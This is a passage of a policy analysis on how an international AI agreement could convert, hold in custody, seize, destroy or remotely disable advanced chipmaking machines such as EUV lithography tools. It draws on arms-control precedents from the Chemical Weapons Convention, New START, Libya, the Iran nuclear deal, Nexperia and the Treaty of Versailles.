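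The Chemical Weapons Convention's distinction between specialised and standard equipment could lead to opposite results in a fab, depending on how "specialised" is defined. If it meant built specially for AI chips, almost nothing would qualify, because the same EUV machine makes phone processors. The owner would lose some masks, some test equipment and perhaps the HBM bonding machines. If it meant any machine that had directly made the forbidden product, as it does for chemical reactors, the owner would lose every lithography, etching and deposition machine on the line. Drafters would have to choose between these definitions before borrowing the convention's wording. A list by machine type would be clearer, and it would include EUV machines but not pumps or overhead tracks.

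Under the convention, monitoring continued after this destruction. For ten years after the OPCW certified a conversion, inspectors could enter the plant at any time, see every area and piece of equipment, and take samples. The country also had to report each year on the plant's activities. After ten years, the OPCW's Executive Council would decide which checks should continue. The MIRI draft would end monitoring at the stage when the convention's ten-year period began.

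Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, according to the OPCW (2025). They destroyed 74 and converted 23, and the OPCW had certified all of them by the end of 2023. Inspectors still visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024, twenty years after Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. This shows that governments can agree on conversions and complete them, but many of these plants were old and had little commercial value. Owners of advanced fabs would press much harder to convert their plants and keep as many machines as possible.

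The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on temporary conversions might suit fabs best. Some countries temporarily converted weapons plants into plants for destroying chemical weapons, and the convention required that restarting weapons production there take at least as long as it would at a closed plant under maintenance. An AI agreement could likewise define a satisfactory conversion by how long it would take to reverse. If the parties chose two years, a fab that had only changed its products would fail the test, and inspectors would keep visiting. A fab whose EUV machines had been sent abroad or scrapped might pass, provided that it could not make AI chips with immersion machines instead.

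### Converted submarines and bombers

The dispute over New START shows what can happen when one side can reverse a conversion that the other cannot easily check. The 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 800 launchers and heavy bombers for long-range nuclear weapons, with no more than 700 deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017), each launcher or bomber counted toward these limits until its owner had converted or eliminated it. A country could therefore meet the limits through conversion and still keep the submarine or aircraft.

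The US Navy disabled 56 missile tubes on its 14 Ohio-class submarines, four of the 24 on each. It removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut. The Air Force made about 30 of its B-52 bombers unable to carry nuclear weapons. According to Russia's description, quoted in The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, workers took out a switch and a connection box needed to arm the weapons, removed cable connectors and capped the wires.

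Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the 56 converted tubes and 41 converted bombers were unable to launch or carry nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. The higher number of bombers probably includes aircraft in storage. The United States answered that the treaty did not require irreversible changes, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes stayed disabled. The treaty's text mostly supports the American position, since it let the converting side choose among several procedures. But it also required that the other side be able to confirm the result, and Russia had reason to doubt a change that mechanics could undo.

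The American answer depended on continued inspections, but both countries stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In response, the United States began withholding updates on the status of its missiles and launchers that June, according to the State Department (2025). In the treaty's last years, Russia had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the converted weapons had stayed converted.

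New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Air Force had estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52 bombers would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each, and one of its managers called the work "relatively easy", according to Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*. Work could begin within a month of the treaty's end and finish by 2029. In February 2026, the command in charge of the bombers said it was ready to restore them if asked, Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reported. Congress had authorised the work but not required it, and the government had not made an official decision, according to Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*. The submarine tubes were slower to change, and Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still counted 20 working tubes per submarine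 in October.

None of these accounts describes the United States restoring a converted weapon while the treaty was in force. The conversions kept it within the treaty's limits while those limits lasted, but left it able to expand its nuclear force cheaply afterwards. Changing what a fab makes would have the same weakness, and reversing the change would take only months. Before signing, the parties could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing on which parts owners must remove and by testing the procedure on one machine while the other side's engineers watch.

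### What conversion saves and who would pay for it

Switching a fab to other chips preserves more than the other options do, because the fab keeps its machines and engineers, and makers of phones, cars and laptops keep their supplier. But the switch does not create new customers. More than half of TSMC's revenue comes from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips. If those orders disappeared, phone makers would get cheaper processors but could not use all the spare capacity, and TSMC would have to shut down some lines.

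Converting an advanced fab to older chips would cost its owner most of the fab's revenue. A finished wafer of 5 nm or 3 nm chips sells for roughly $15,000–20,000, compared with about $3,000 for a wafer of 28 nm chips. At 30,000 wafers a month, yearly revenue would fall from around $6 billion to $1.1 billion. If the fab cost $15 billion and machines made up three-quarters of that, writing off the machines over five years would cost over $2 billion a year. That is more than the converted fab's revenue, even before paying for staff, electricity and silicon, so few owners would agree to convert without compensation.

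Memory makers would lose less from giving up HBM. A gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could make much more ordinary memory with the same machines. They would give up high profit margins and some expensive stacking equipment, while buyers of computers and phones would pay less.

Nvidia has no fab to convert and would lose most of its business under a ban on AI chip production. Companies that already own many AI chips would gain, because their chips would become scarce. Most of those companies are American, so China could reasonably object that the ban would preserve the American lead in computing power. It might demand limits on the use of existing chips in return.

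Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country normally pays both to destroy its production facilities and to have them inspected. If an AI agreement copied this rule, Taiwan would bear much of the cost of a deal negotiated mainly by the United States and China. The MIRI draft would charge the technical body's regular budget to members of the Executive Council, so the United States and China would pay for the inspectors at first. Article VI of the draft provides no compensation for the owners of converted fabs.

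## Seizing machines or holding them in custody

Conversion leaves a machine with its owner. If other governments do not trust the owner with it, someone else can take control of the machine without damaging it. A government could seize machines from its own companies, take control of a company and leave the machines in place, or send the machines to another country. Inspectors could also seal the machines where they stand.

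| Act | Legal authority | Compensation | Who holds the keys | What others must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking machines from a domestic firm | National law | Usually the market value | The firm's own government | That the government has every declared machine and is not running any |
| Taking control of a firm | Emergency powers or company law | None at first, since the owner keeps its shares; courts may award damages | New managers, at least on paper | That staff at every site obey the new managers |
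| Removal to another country | Consent of the government giving them up | Whatever the governments negotiate | The receiving government | That every crate arrives with the right parts inside |
| Storage on site under seal | A treaty, plus a national law that binds the owner | Rent or nothing, depending on national law | The owner keeps the building; inspectors control the seals | That the seals are intact and the machine is complete |

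A government that seizes machines from its own firms does little to reassure its rivals, because it could then run the machines in secret. Such a seizure would therefore have to be a step towards sealing, removing or destroying them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that governments could halt all production of new AI chips because so few fabs, packaging plants and equipment suppliers exist. But the paper covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that are the main obstacles to seizing equipment.

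### What a government would owe its own firms

An American president probably could not seize chipmaking machines by order alone. When Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. Congress would need to pass a law, as it did in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

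The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. Scher and colleagues mention the clause as a legal route for moving AI chips into monitored data centres, although under their draft treaty the chips could stay in private ownership.

The compensation owed for chipmaking machines would depend on what the government did with them. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes movable property, in that case part of a raisin grower's crop. But in 1992 the Court suggested that owners of movable property should expect new regulations to make it worthless occasionally. The government might therefore owe Intel the full value of an EUV machine that it hauled away, but nothing for one that it forbade Intel to use. A machine sealed inside Intel's fab falls between these cases,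 and the courts would have to decide whether the government owed anything for it.

The owner would also lose more than the price of the machines. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the owner deserved payment for lost customers as well as rent. Fab owners would have a similar claim on a much larger scale. At around $200 million each, 300 standard EUV machines would cost $60 billion new. But if a $15 billion fab has 15 of them, they account for only $3 billion, and another $8 billion of equipment would be much less useful without them. Buying all the equipment in 30 such fabs would cost about $330 billion before any deduction for age. Much of that cost would arise in Taiwan and South Korea, so the parties would have to agree on how to share it. They would also need to set a valuation date, because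 a machine that nobody may use has almost no market price.

Some people who want to dismantle all AI chip production propose that governments buy out the companies and pay a large premium to anyone who hands over unaccounted-for chips. Purchases have helped remove dangerous material before, as in 1994, when the United States bought about 600 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. But if a premium also applied to machines, owners would have a reason to leave some off their declarations and sell them later. It would be safer to pay owners the ordinary price during a short amnesty and keep the premium for employees who report a hidden machine.

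### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The recent Dutch intervention at Nexperia shows that a government may gain little by taking control of a company. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

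In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act because it feared that Nexperia's technology and production equipment would move to China. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) reports that the government's order prohibited Nexperia for one year from significantly changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. The government did not take any shares or machines. Soon afterwards a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under independent administration.

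China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which left carmakers short of chips. After talks in November 2025, the Dutch government suspended its order and China eased the restrictions. The court's measures stayed in force, although Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* describes the suspension as the return of control to China. In February 2026 the court extended the measures until its investigation of Nexperia ends.

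The new managers never gained control of all the machines. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). They have since begun approving Chinese wafer suppliers and making chips on 300 mm wafers. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they set up a competing supply chain in China, as Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

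Wingtech is suing Nexperia and three of its executives in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. The court has frozen Nexperia's ownership stakes in five Chinese companies until August 2029. Cybernews reports that Wingtech also wants $8 billion from the Dutch government, though legal experts think it very unlikely to win that much.

In November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. More than a year after the intervention, the Dutch managers run the business outside China, the Chinese subsidiaries run themselves, and no court has decided what either side owes the other.

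Governments that took over larger chipmakers could also fail to gain control of their plants abroad. Taking over Samsung would not by itself give South Korea control of the company's memory fab in Xi'an, China, and whoever took over TSMC might not control its fab in Nanjing, China. Company records would be a poor substitute for visiting each site. Tom's Hardware reports that Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57 percent of the company's assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech can no longer enter. However, the Dutch acted alone against a foreign owner, and China would have less reason to retaliate against a seizure it had agreed to in a treaty.

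### Moving and storing an EUV machine

An EUV machine fills about 40 freight containers and takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. Moving 300 machines would take 12,000 containers and 900 flights. Before each move, technicians would have to separate the modules, drain the cooling water and seal the optics against dust and moisture. Few people outside ASML know how to do this, so the parties would depend on the company's cooperation.

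Inspectors would need an unbroken record of every crate. For AI chips, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of a transfer, approval from the technical body, and a chance for inspectors to watch. For international transfers, both countries would also coordinate with that body on the route, custody and receipt. These rules would also suit manufacturing machines if inspectors saw what went into the crates. Otherwise, an owner could ship an empty housing and keep the optics for an undeclared machine.

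Companies already store chipmaking equipment in warehouses, and the trade in used DUV machines shows that stored equipment can work again. EUV machines are more delicate. Their mirrors have dozens of reflective layers, each a few nanometres thick, and even a thin film of dirt absorbs the light. Companies also have little experience of storing EUV machines for years, because fabs have kept nearly all of them running. Over a decade, rubber seals would harden, suppliers would stop making some of the electronics, and engineers who knew the older models would retire. Even a perfectly preserved machine might never run again if ASML closed for lack of customers.

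Machines in long storage could gradually become unusable. The parties could prevent this by paying ASML to maintain them, train staff and stock spare parts. But those staff and parts would also help a country restart production in breach of the agreement. Governments should decide before signing whether they want the machines to be usable in ten years, because the machines could deteriorate beyond use if the decision is delayed.

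Sealing a machine in its own fab avoids having to dismantle and move it. But its owner could restart it within weeks of breaking the seal, much sooner than a machine in crates. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell from a distance that the fab was idle. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that a fab has shut down. However, a fab that kept its cleanroom running to protect the machines would still use a lot of electricity for fans and cooling, so inspectors would need a meter on each machine as well as one on the building.

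Reinstalling stored machines would be slow if every country wanted them back at once. If ASML's crews could reinstall them only as fast as the company builds new ones, 300 machines would take more than four years. But a country needs only three or four machines to supply chips for a gigawatt of data centres a year, and it could have those running within months.

### Libya gives up its centrifuges

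Libya is the clearest example of removal by consent. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Most of the parts that had arrived were still unassembled.

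The IAEA checked and sealed Libya's equipment, while American and British teams packed it and took it away. In January 2004 an American transport plane carried about 25 tonnes of the most sensitive items, including centrifuge parts, to Tennessee. A ship followed in March with more than 1,000 tons of other nuclear and missile equipment, roughly the weight of five EUV machines.

Removal was quick partly because Libya had hardly begun to use the equipment and had no industry that depended on it. Even so, the inventory was hard to complete. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya but missed one container, which reached Tripoli the following March. To catch a missed shipment like this, inspectors would have to compare what a country hands over with its suppliers' records, which would be easier when the supplier is ASML than when it is a smuggling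 network.

Libya received political concessions for the machines but no payment. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, complained that he had received too little, but he could not take the equipment back. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

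The holder of a machine can also learn from it. American experts reportedly studied the Libyan centrifuges for weaknesses, because Iran used almost the same model. TSMC and ASML would fear similar study if their machines went to a rival country. A treaty could prohibit the holder from opening the crates, but that would require inspectors at the storage site too.

### Iran's centrifuges under seal

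The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran's surplus centrifuges in Iran. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Iran agreed to cut its basic IR-1 centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,100 and operate only 5,060 of those. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* reports that workers removed the rest in about two months, including some 2,000 from the underground plant at Fordow. They stored the removed machines in a hall at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, where the IAEA was to monitor them continuously for 15 years.

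Iran still owned the stored centrifuges and could take them out under supervision to replace broken ones. In return, it agreed not to make more IR-1s until its stock of spares ran low. An agreement on chipmaking equipment could copy this arrangement by letting permitted fabs take parts from sealed machines, so that they order fewer new ones.

The deal also covered centrifuge manufacturing. For 20 years, Iran was to declare its stocks of rotors (the spinning tubes) and bellows (the flexible joints between them), and let inspectors monitor these and the machines that made them. Otherwise, Iran could have left the old centrifuges under seal and built new ones elsewhere. For EUV machines, the equivalent would be to monitor the optics that Zeiss makes.

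Iran's compensation was sanctions relief, which depended on verification. Under *UNSC Res 2231*, earlier UN Security Council sanctions resolutions lapsed only after the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the required steps. An AI agreement could similarly release payment for each machine once inspectors had sealed it. Storage could also be temporary. According to *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, part of the deal's text published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), Iran would store fuel for its old Arak reactor under continuous monitoring until the redesigned reactor was running.

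The storage arrangement failed along with the rest of the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By 2021 Iran was installing IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz. It had earlier put about a thousand centrifuges of this more advanced model into storage. The IAEA could use its seals and cameras to warn other governments that Iran was using stored machines, but it could not stop Iran from using them.

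Inspectors then lost track of new production as well. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring under the deal. Cameras went on recording, but Iran kept the recordings. That June, sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the cameras there for several months. A year later it took down 27 more cameras at its nuclear sites. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. New cameras could not restore that knowledge, because nobody outside Iran knew how many parts its workshops had made in the meantime.

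IAEA inspectors' access in Iran has worsened since Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

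EUV machines would be easier to track in one respect than the centrifuges Iran made in small workshops. Only ASML sells EUV machines, so an outside record of production would survive if a country expelled inspectors. This advantage would not apply to the immersion machines that China plans to build for itself.

### Who could take the machines back

The best argument for custody is that a government may not accept anything stricter. Scher and colleagues intend their restrictions to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. A government that expects the restrictions to end one day, or doubts that they are necessary, will more readily lock up a $200 million machine than scrap it. Custody also lets the parties correct mistakes by releasing a few machines if the world turns out to need more chips for hospitals or power grids.

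Opponents of custody can answer that it also leaves the machines available for dangerous use, mainly by whoever controls the building. Iran is good evidence for this. Monitoring there was supposed to last 15 or 20 years but lasted about five, and Iran still had its machines when it ended. Libya could not get its centrifuges back because they were in a foreign country.

Storing the machines abroad would do more to prevent a breakout than storing them at home. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to make shared export controls robust against a member that later broke the agreement. Custody abroad would partly address this problem, because the member would have to recover its machines from another country. But no country is an obvious choice to hold them. China would object to storing machines in the United States, and Taiwan would object to storing them in China.

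A multinational store might be more acceptable. Since 2019 the IAEA has owned a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which shows that an international body can own sensitive material on a member's territory. The host could still seize the machines, but the parties could reduce that risk by choosing a country without advanced fabs. Such a country would have no suitable cleanroom and few engineers able to assemble EUV machines, so other governments would have months to respond.

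Locks on chipmaking machines would serve mainly to reveal a break-in. Dividing the keys among several parties would add less security than it seems, because soldiers can cut the locks. Under Nepal's 2006 peace agreement, for example, Maoist fighters put their weapons in containers and kept the keys, while the United Nations watched with cameras and alarms. The army locked up an equal number of weapons on the same terms. This worked for several years because each side would have known if the other opened its containers, and because both wanted the peace to last.

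Splitting up the machines would be a stronger barrier. The frames could stay in Taiwan while a second country held the projection optics and a third held the light sources. Anyone who seized one store would have only part of a machine, and Zeiss could refuse to supply replacement optics. Inspectors would also have far fewer crates to move than if whole machines went abroad. But the country with the optics might use them as spares in its own fabs, so inspectors would have to count them regularly.

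Divided custody also lets any one government block the machines' return forever if their release requires everyone's agreement, and owners may regard such storage as confiscation. If the machines instead go back on a fixed date unless everyone agrees to an extension, one government can end the restrictions by refusing to extend them. The parties could compromise by returning a few machines each year after an agreed date, with a right to stop if inspectors found a violation. Even these returns would have to be slow, because a country could break out of the agreement with only a few machines.

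## Destroying or disabling machines

Unlike custody, destruction prevents a machine from returning to use. It therefore appeals to people who expect governments to break their promises, and to people who want AI hardware gone for good. The modular design of lithography machines complicates verification, because an owner can remove modules and use them elsewhere.

### The proposal to dismantle the supply chain

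Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, calls on governments to get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger is an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. He argues that progress in AI depends on enormous spending on hardware, so governments could stop it by removing the hardware, without watching what everyone does with a computer. He proposes this as a third option in response to a documentary that, he complains, offered only two: government surveillance of everyone, or terrorists free to make biological weapons with AI.

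He thinks governments could do this easily if they wanted to, because the main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. He wants an international commitment that lets countries check on one another, and he expects the United States to be the main obstacle because it is furthest ahead. Governments might also have to monitor people who have worked in the industry, in case they start again in secret, but he says this would fall far short of mass surveillance. *AI is not inevitable*, an earlier post in the same newsletter, gives the moral premise that a big risk is not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it.

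Krueger also argues that the alternatives are worse. If dangerous AI gets steadily cheaper to build, governments may keep tightening surveillance. If a disaster surprises them, they may start bombing data centres and set off a world war. He adds that dismantling becomes less effective with every year of delay, because there are more chips to find and more people know how to make them.

Krueger's essay is unclear about how much ordinary chip production would end. One reader asked whether he wanted to close TSMC entirely, which would be hard to reconcile with his expectation that people will keep buying phones and laptops. The reader also pointed out that Krueger mentions closing mines, which could stop production of anything that uses high-quality silicon. The mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. Krueger mistakenly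 describes them as the source of most high-quality silicon. Closing the mines would hurt makers of car chips and solar panels as well as TSMC.

Krueger claims that undoing a decade of progress in AI hardware would take little from consumers except AI, because phones and laptops have hardly improved. Taking the world's fabs back a decade, to 2016, would make AI chips much worse but would not eliminate them. In April 2016, Nvidia announced the P100, an AI chip with high-bandwidth memory, made by a 16 nm process without any EUV machines. It has about 2 percent of the H100's processing power by the measure in the MIRI draft. A year later, Nvidia reached about 13 percent with the V100, which TSMC made by a slightly refined version of the same process. Most of that gain came from adding matrix units, and engineers sent back to 2016 fabs would still know how to design better chips.

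Governments would also disagree about which machines to destroy. If they destroyed only EUV machines, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would bear nearly all the losses, while China has no confirmed EUV machines. The United States would probably insist on including immersion machines, but destroying those would remove much of fabs' capacity to make ordinary memory and processors.

### When a machine counts as destroyed

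A machine can reasonably be considered destroyed if its remains would not help anyone build or repair a machine faster. By this test, a machine with its optics removed or its control panel smashed is only disabled. A stripped steel frame might count as destroyed, provided that having to make a new frame would not delay rebuilding.

The INF Treaty let a missile's owner remove the warhead and guidance system before the rest was destroyed. This was acceptable because the treaty banned missiles, not warheads. The treaty also required launchers to be cut at places other than the assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt the pieces back together. An agreement on chipmaking machines should copy the rule about cuts but not let owners keep the most valuable parts.

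| Part of an EUV machine | What it does | How an owner could reuse it | What would destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection optics | Mirrors that shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer | In another machine of the same model | Breaking the body of every mirror |
| Illumination optics | Mirrors that shape the light before it reaches the mask | In another machine of the same model | Breaking the body of every mirror |
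| Light source | Produces tin droplets, turns them into plasma and collects the light | As a spare, whole or in parts | Breaking the collector mirror and droplet generator; cutting up the vessel and laser |
| Wafer and mask stages | Hold the wafer and mask and move them with nanometre accuracy | As a spare | Cutting up the stages, motors and position sensors |
| Frame and vacuum chamber | Keep everything aligned | As the base for a rebuilt machine | Cutting away from the joints |
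| Control electronics | Run the machine and store the fab's settings | As spares | Shredding the circuit boards and drives |

Scratching the mirrors would not be enough, because a specialist might be able to strip off the thin reflective coating and apply a new one. The precisely shaped body underneath takes much longer to make. Software does not appear in the table because inspectors could never show that every copy was gone.

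Inspectors would also have to account for parts that were not inside a machine. Suppose Zeiss's records list 320 delivered sets of EUV projection optics. Inspectors watch the destruction of 300 machines, find 12 spare sets in warehouses, and confirm that owners had already scrapped three. Anyone with the five missing sets and the other modules could rebuild five machines, enough to make chips for more than a gigawatt of data centres a year. Inspectors would need similar records for light sources and stages, although a shortage of any one essential module would prevent a rebuild.

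Destroying the machines would achieve little unless the parties also restricted the suppliers, because ASML could replace every machine within a few years. For a ban to last, the parties would have to shut down or supervise ASML's assembly halls and the equipment Zeiss uses to polish and measure mirrors.

### Eliminating a machine in front of inspectors

Baker proposes "elimination inspections" to catch owners who secretly keep chips or machines they claim to have destroyed. Inspectors would watch the agreed procedure, and cameras would cover the facility when the inspectors were away. Owners could instead store the items until they were obsolete. This might suit AI chips, but lithography machines stay useful for too long. Baker says little else about the procedure, so the following steps partly adapt his methods for other inspections.

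To identify the machine, inspectors would first check the tags on its frame and optics against the declaration, and the serial numbers of its other modules against ASML's service records. They should also watch it print a test wafer. Otherwise, an owner could put worn-out modules in an old frame, hand that over, and keep the good parts.

The optics should be destroyed first because they are the hardest parts to replace. This should happen in a room near the cleanroom, since a long journey would give someone a chance to swap them, and cutting steel and breaking glass on the production floor would contaminate any machines still allowed to run. Trucks could take the remaining modules to a declared elimination facility, with the video cameras and satellite positioning devices that Baker suggests for transport.

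For each machine, the inspectors would then sign a record listing each module's serial number, the method and date of its destruction, and the weight of the remains. Each party would get a copy. Ordinary pumps, cables and scrap steel could be sold. The mirror fragments should be crushed, since a rival might learn something from the coating, and the drives should be shredded, since they contain the fab's production settings.

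If each machine took two weeks and ten teams worked at once, 300 machines would take 60 weeks. Governments would worry about going first, so they could work in matched stages, starting each stage only after inspectors had signed the records for the previous one.

Article V of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires certified destruction of chips, but the draft provides no equivalent certificate for chipmaking machines. Article VI only has the technical body oversee the decommissioning of a factory, and the withdrawal rules do not define what makes equipment permanently inoperable. The ban on salvaging components applies only to chips.

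Article XI has another gap. It lets the Executive Council require a violator to give up "AI hardware", which the draft defines as computer hardware for training and running AI, including chips, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. Read literally, this definition excludes EUV machines, so the council could not require a violator to give them up. This is probably an oversight, and the drafters could fix it by adding chipmaking equipment to both articles.

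### Switching machines off remotely

ASML has assured the Dutch government that it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in insideHPC's *TSMC’s ASML Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Down* (2024). The Netherlands has also run simulations of an invasion. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment, but Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had earlier hinted that the machines would not work for an invader.

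How the shutdown would work is less clear. TNW (2024) reports that ASML could shut the machines down through the software updates they need during maintenance. If so, an invader might prevent this by refusing updates and disconnecting the machines from outside networks, unless ASML had already installed a program that stopped the machines after a period without contact. Evertiq's *ASML* suggests that a switch would probably be unnecessary, because the machines need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay during an invasion.

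A remote shutdown would be useful mainly because it could stop a violator's machines within minutes, while sanctions and spare-parts bans would take months. But it would leave the machines undamaged, and their owner might eventually restart them by replacing the control electronics. Other governments would also have to trust ASML that the shutdown worked, or watch a test on a running production line. Fab owners would worry that a hacker could trigger the shutdown.

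The switch would also be missing from the machines in Chinese-owned fabs, where the United States most wants one. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* reports a shut-off for ASML's EUV machines, but the machines in Chinese-owned fabs are DUV models.

### Withdrawing service and parts

A supplier can also disable machines slowly by refusing to maintain them. There is little public evidence on how quickly output would fall, apart from the unsupported estimate of 12 to 18 months mentioned earlier.

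A rough calculation for one EUV part shows why the decline could be gradual. The collector mirror in the light source sits close to the exploding tin and slowly loses reflectivity. At 50,000 droplets a second, a machine uses a billion droplets in 5.6 hours, so with 90 percent uptime it would use about 1,400 billion in a year. Suppose the mirror loses 0.05 percent of its remaining reflectivity with each billion. After a year, the share left would be

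0.9995^1,400 ≈ 0.50

With half the light, each exposure would take twice as long. Averaged over the year, the machine would still produce more than 70 percent of its normal output, or around 750,000 working dies at the speed and yield assumed earlier. The loss rate is an assumption, and another part might fail first. If the droplet generator wore out and the fab had no spare, the machine would stop at once. Output would therefore depend heavily on which spare parts the owner had stockpiled.

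The experience of two Chinese memory makers suggests that withdrawing service does the most damage before a fab is running well. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua on a restricted list as the company was preparing to start production at a new fab. American engineers left within days, and the project stalled within months. Yangtze Memory lost its American engineers in October 2022, when it already had a working fab and experienced staff. With help from Chinese toolmakers, it was selling flash memory with about 270 layers by early 2025, up from 232. Its success does not show that a Chinese fab could maintain ASML's machines, because flash memory depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography.

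Owners can also obtain parts through other fabs. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes an automated track that carries wafers between two SMIC buildings. The United States restricts sales to one, which works on advanced chips, but allows the other to import dual-purpose machines because it officially runs only older processes. SemiAnalysis considers them effectively one fab. A supplier that serviced only the permitted building could not easily prevent its parts from being moved to the restricted one.

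A servicing ban needs the support of every country with a capable supplier. For example, either Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton can supply the lasers for immersion machines. Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, told Congress that US controls on American toolmakers were sound, but that the United States had struggled to get its allies to match them. The White House also called for new controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, 'Creative' Enforcement* (2025). Allied cooperation was still incomplete almost a year later, when the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment that would give US agencies 120 days to report on their efforts to agree joint controls with allied suppliers.

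Supplier countries could agree in a treaty to stop servicing machines after a confirmed violation. This would be a moderate response, and they could reverse it if the violator complied. But the threat would give every fab owner a reason to hoard spare parts, so the treaty would also have to limit stocks of them.

### German arms machinery after 1919

After the First World War, the victors tried to destroy the ability of Germany, a major industrial power, to make weapons. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 and let only a few approved factories supply it. All other arms factories had to close or switch to civilian work. An Allied control commission with several hundred officers supervised this from 1920 until January 1927.

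The commission's totals looked impressive. Germany gave up more than 33,000 artillery pieces and over 4 million rifles. At the Krupp works in Essen alone, workers destroyed about 9,300 machines weighing 60,000 tons, as much as 300 EUV machines. They also destroyed some 800,000 gauges, moulds and other tools. Without the gauges, a factory could not make parts that fitted together.

Inspectors had difficulty with machines that could make both military and civilian goods, such as lathes, which can turn gun barrels or axles. The commission generally had specialised arms machinery destroyed and let firms keep ordinary machine tools for civilian production. This was sensible because the country still needed goods such as locomotives, but it left much of the equipment for rearmament in place.

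Concealment was common. The German liaison officers who accompanied inspectors usually knew the destination in advance, which gave factories time to hide things. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, Germany stopped cooperating, and inspections largely ceased for more than a year. A general inspection that began in September 1924 found enough violations for the Allies to delay their withdrawal from Cologne by a year.

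German firms also moved work abroad, where the commission had no authority. Krupp bought a large stake in the Swedish arms maker Bofors and sent gun designers there, while German shipbuilders designed submarines through a company in The Hague. Krupp's staff later wrote that by 1933 they had completed the most important guns used in 1939–41. After that, Germany needed only a few years to equip a large army.

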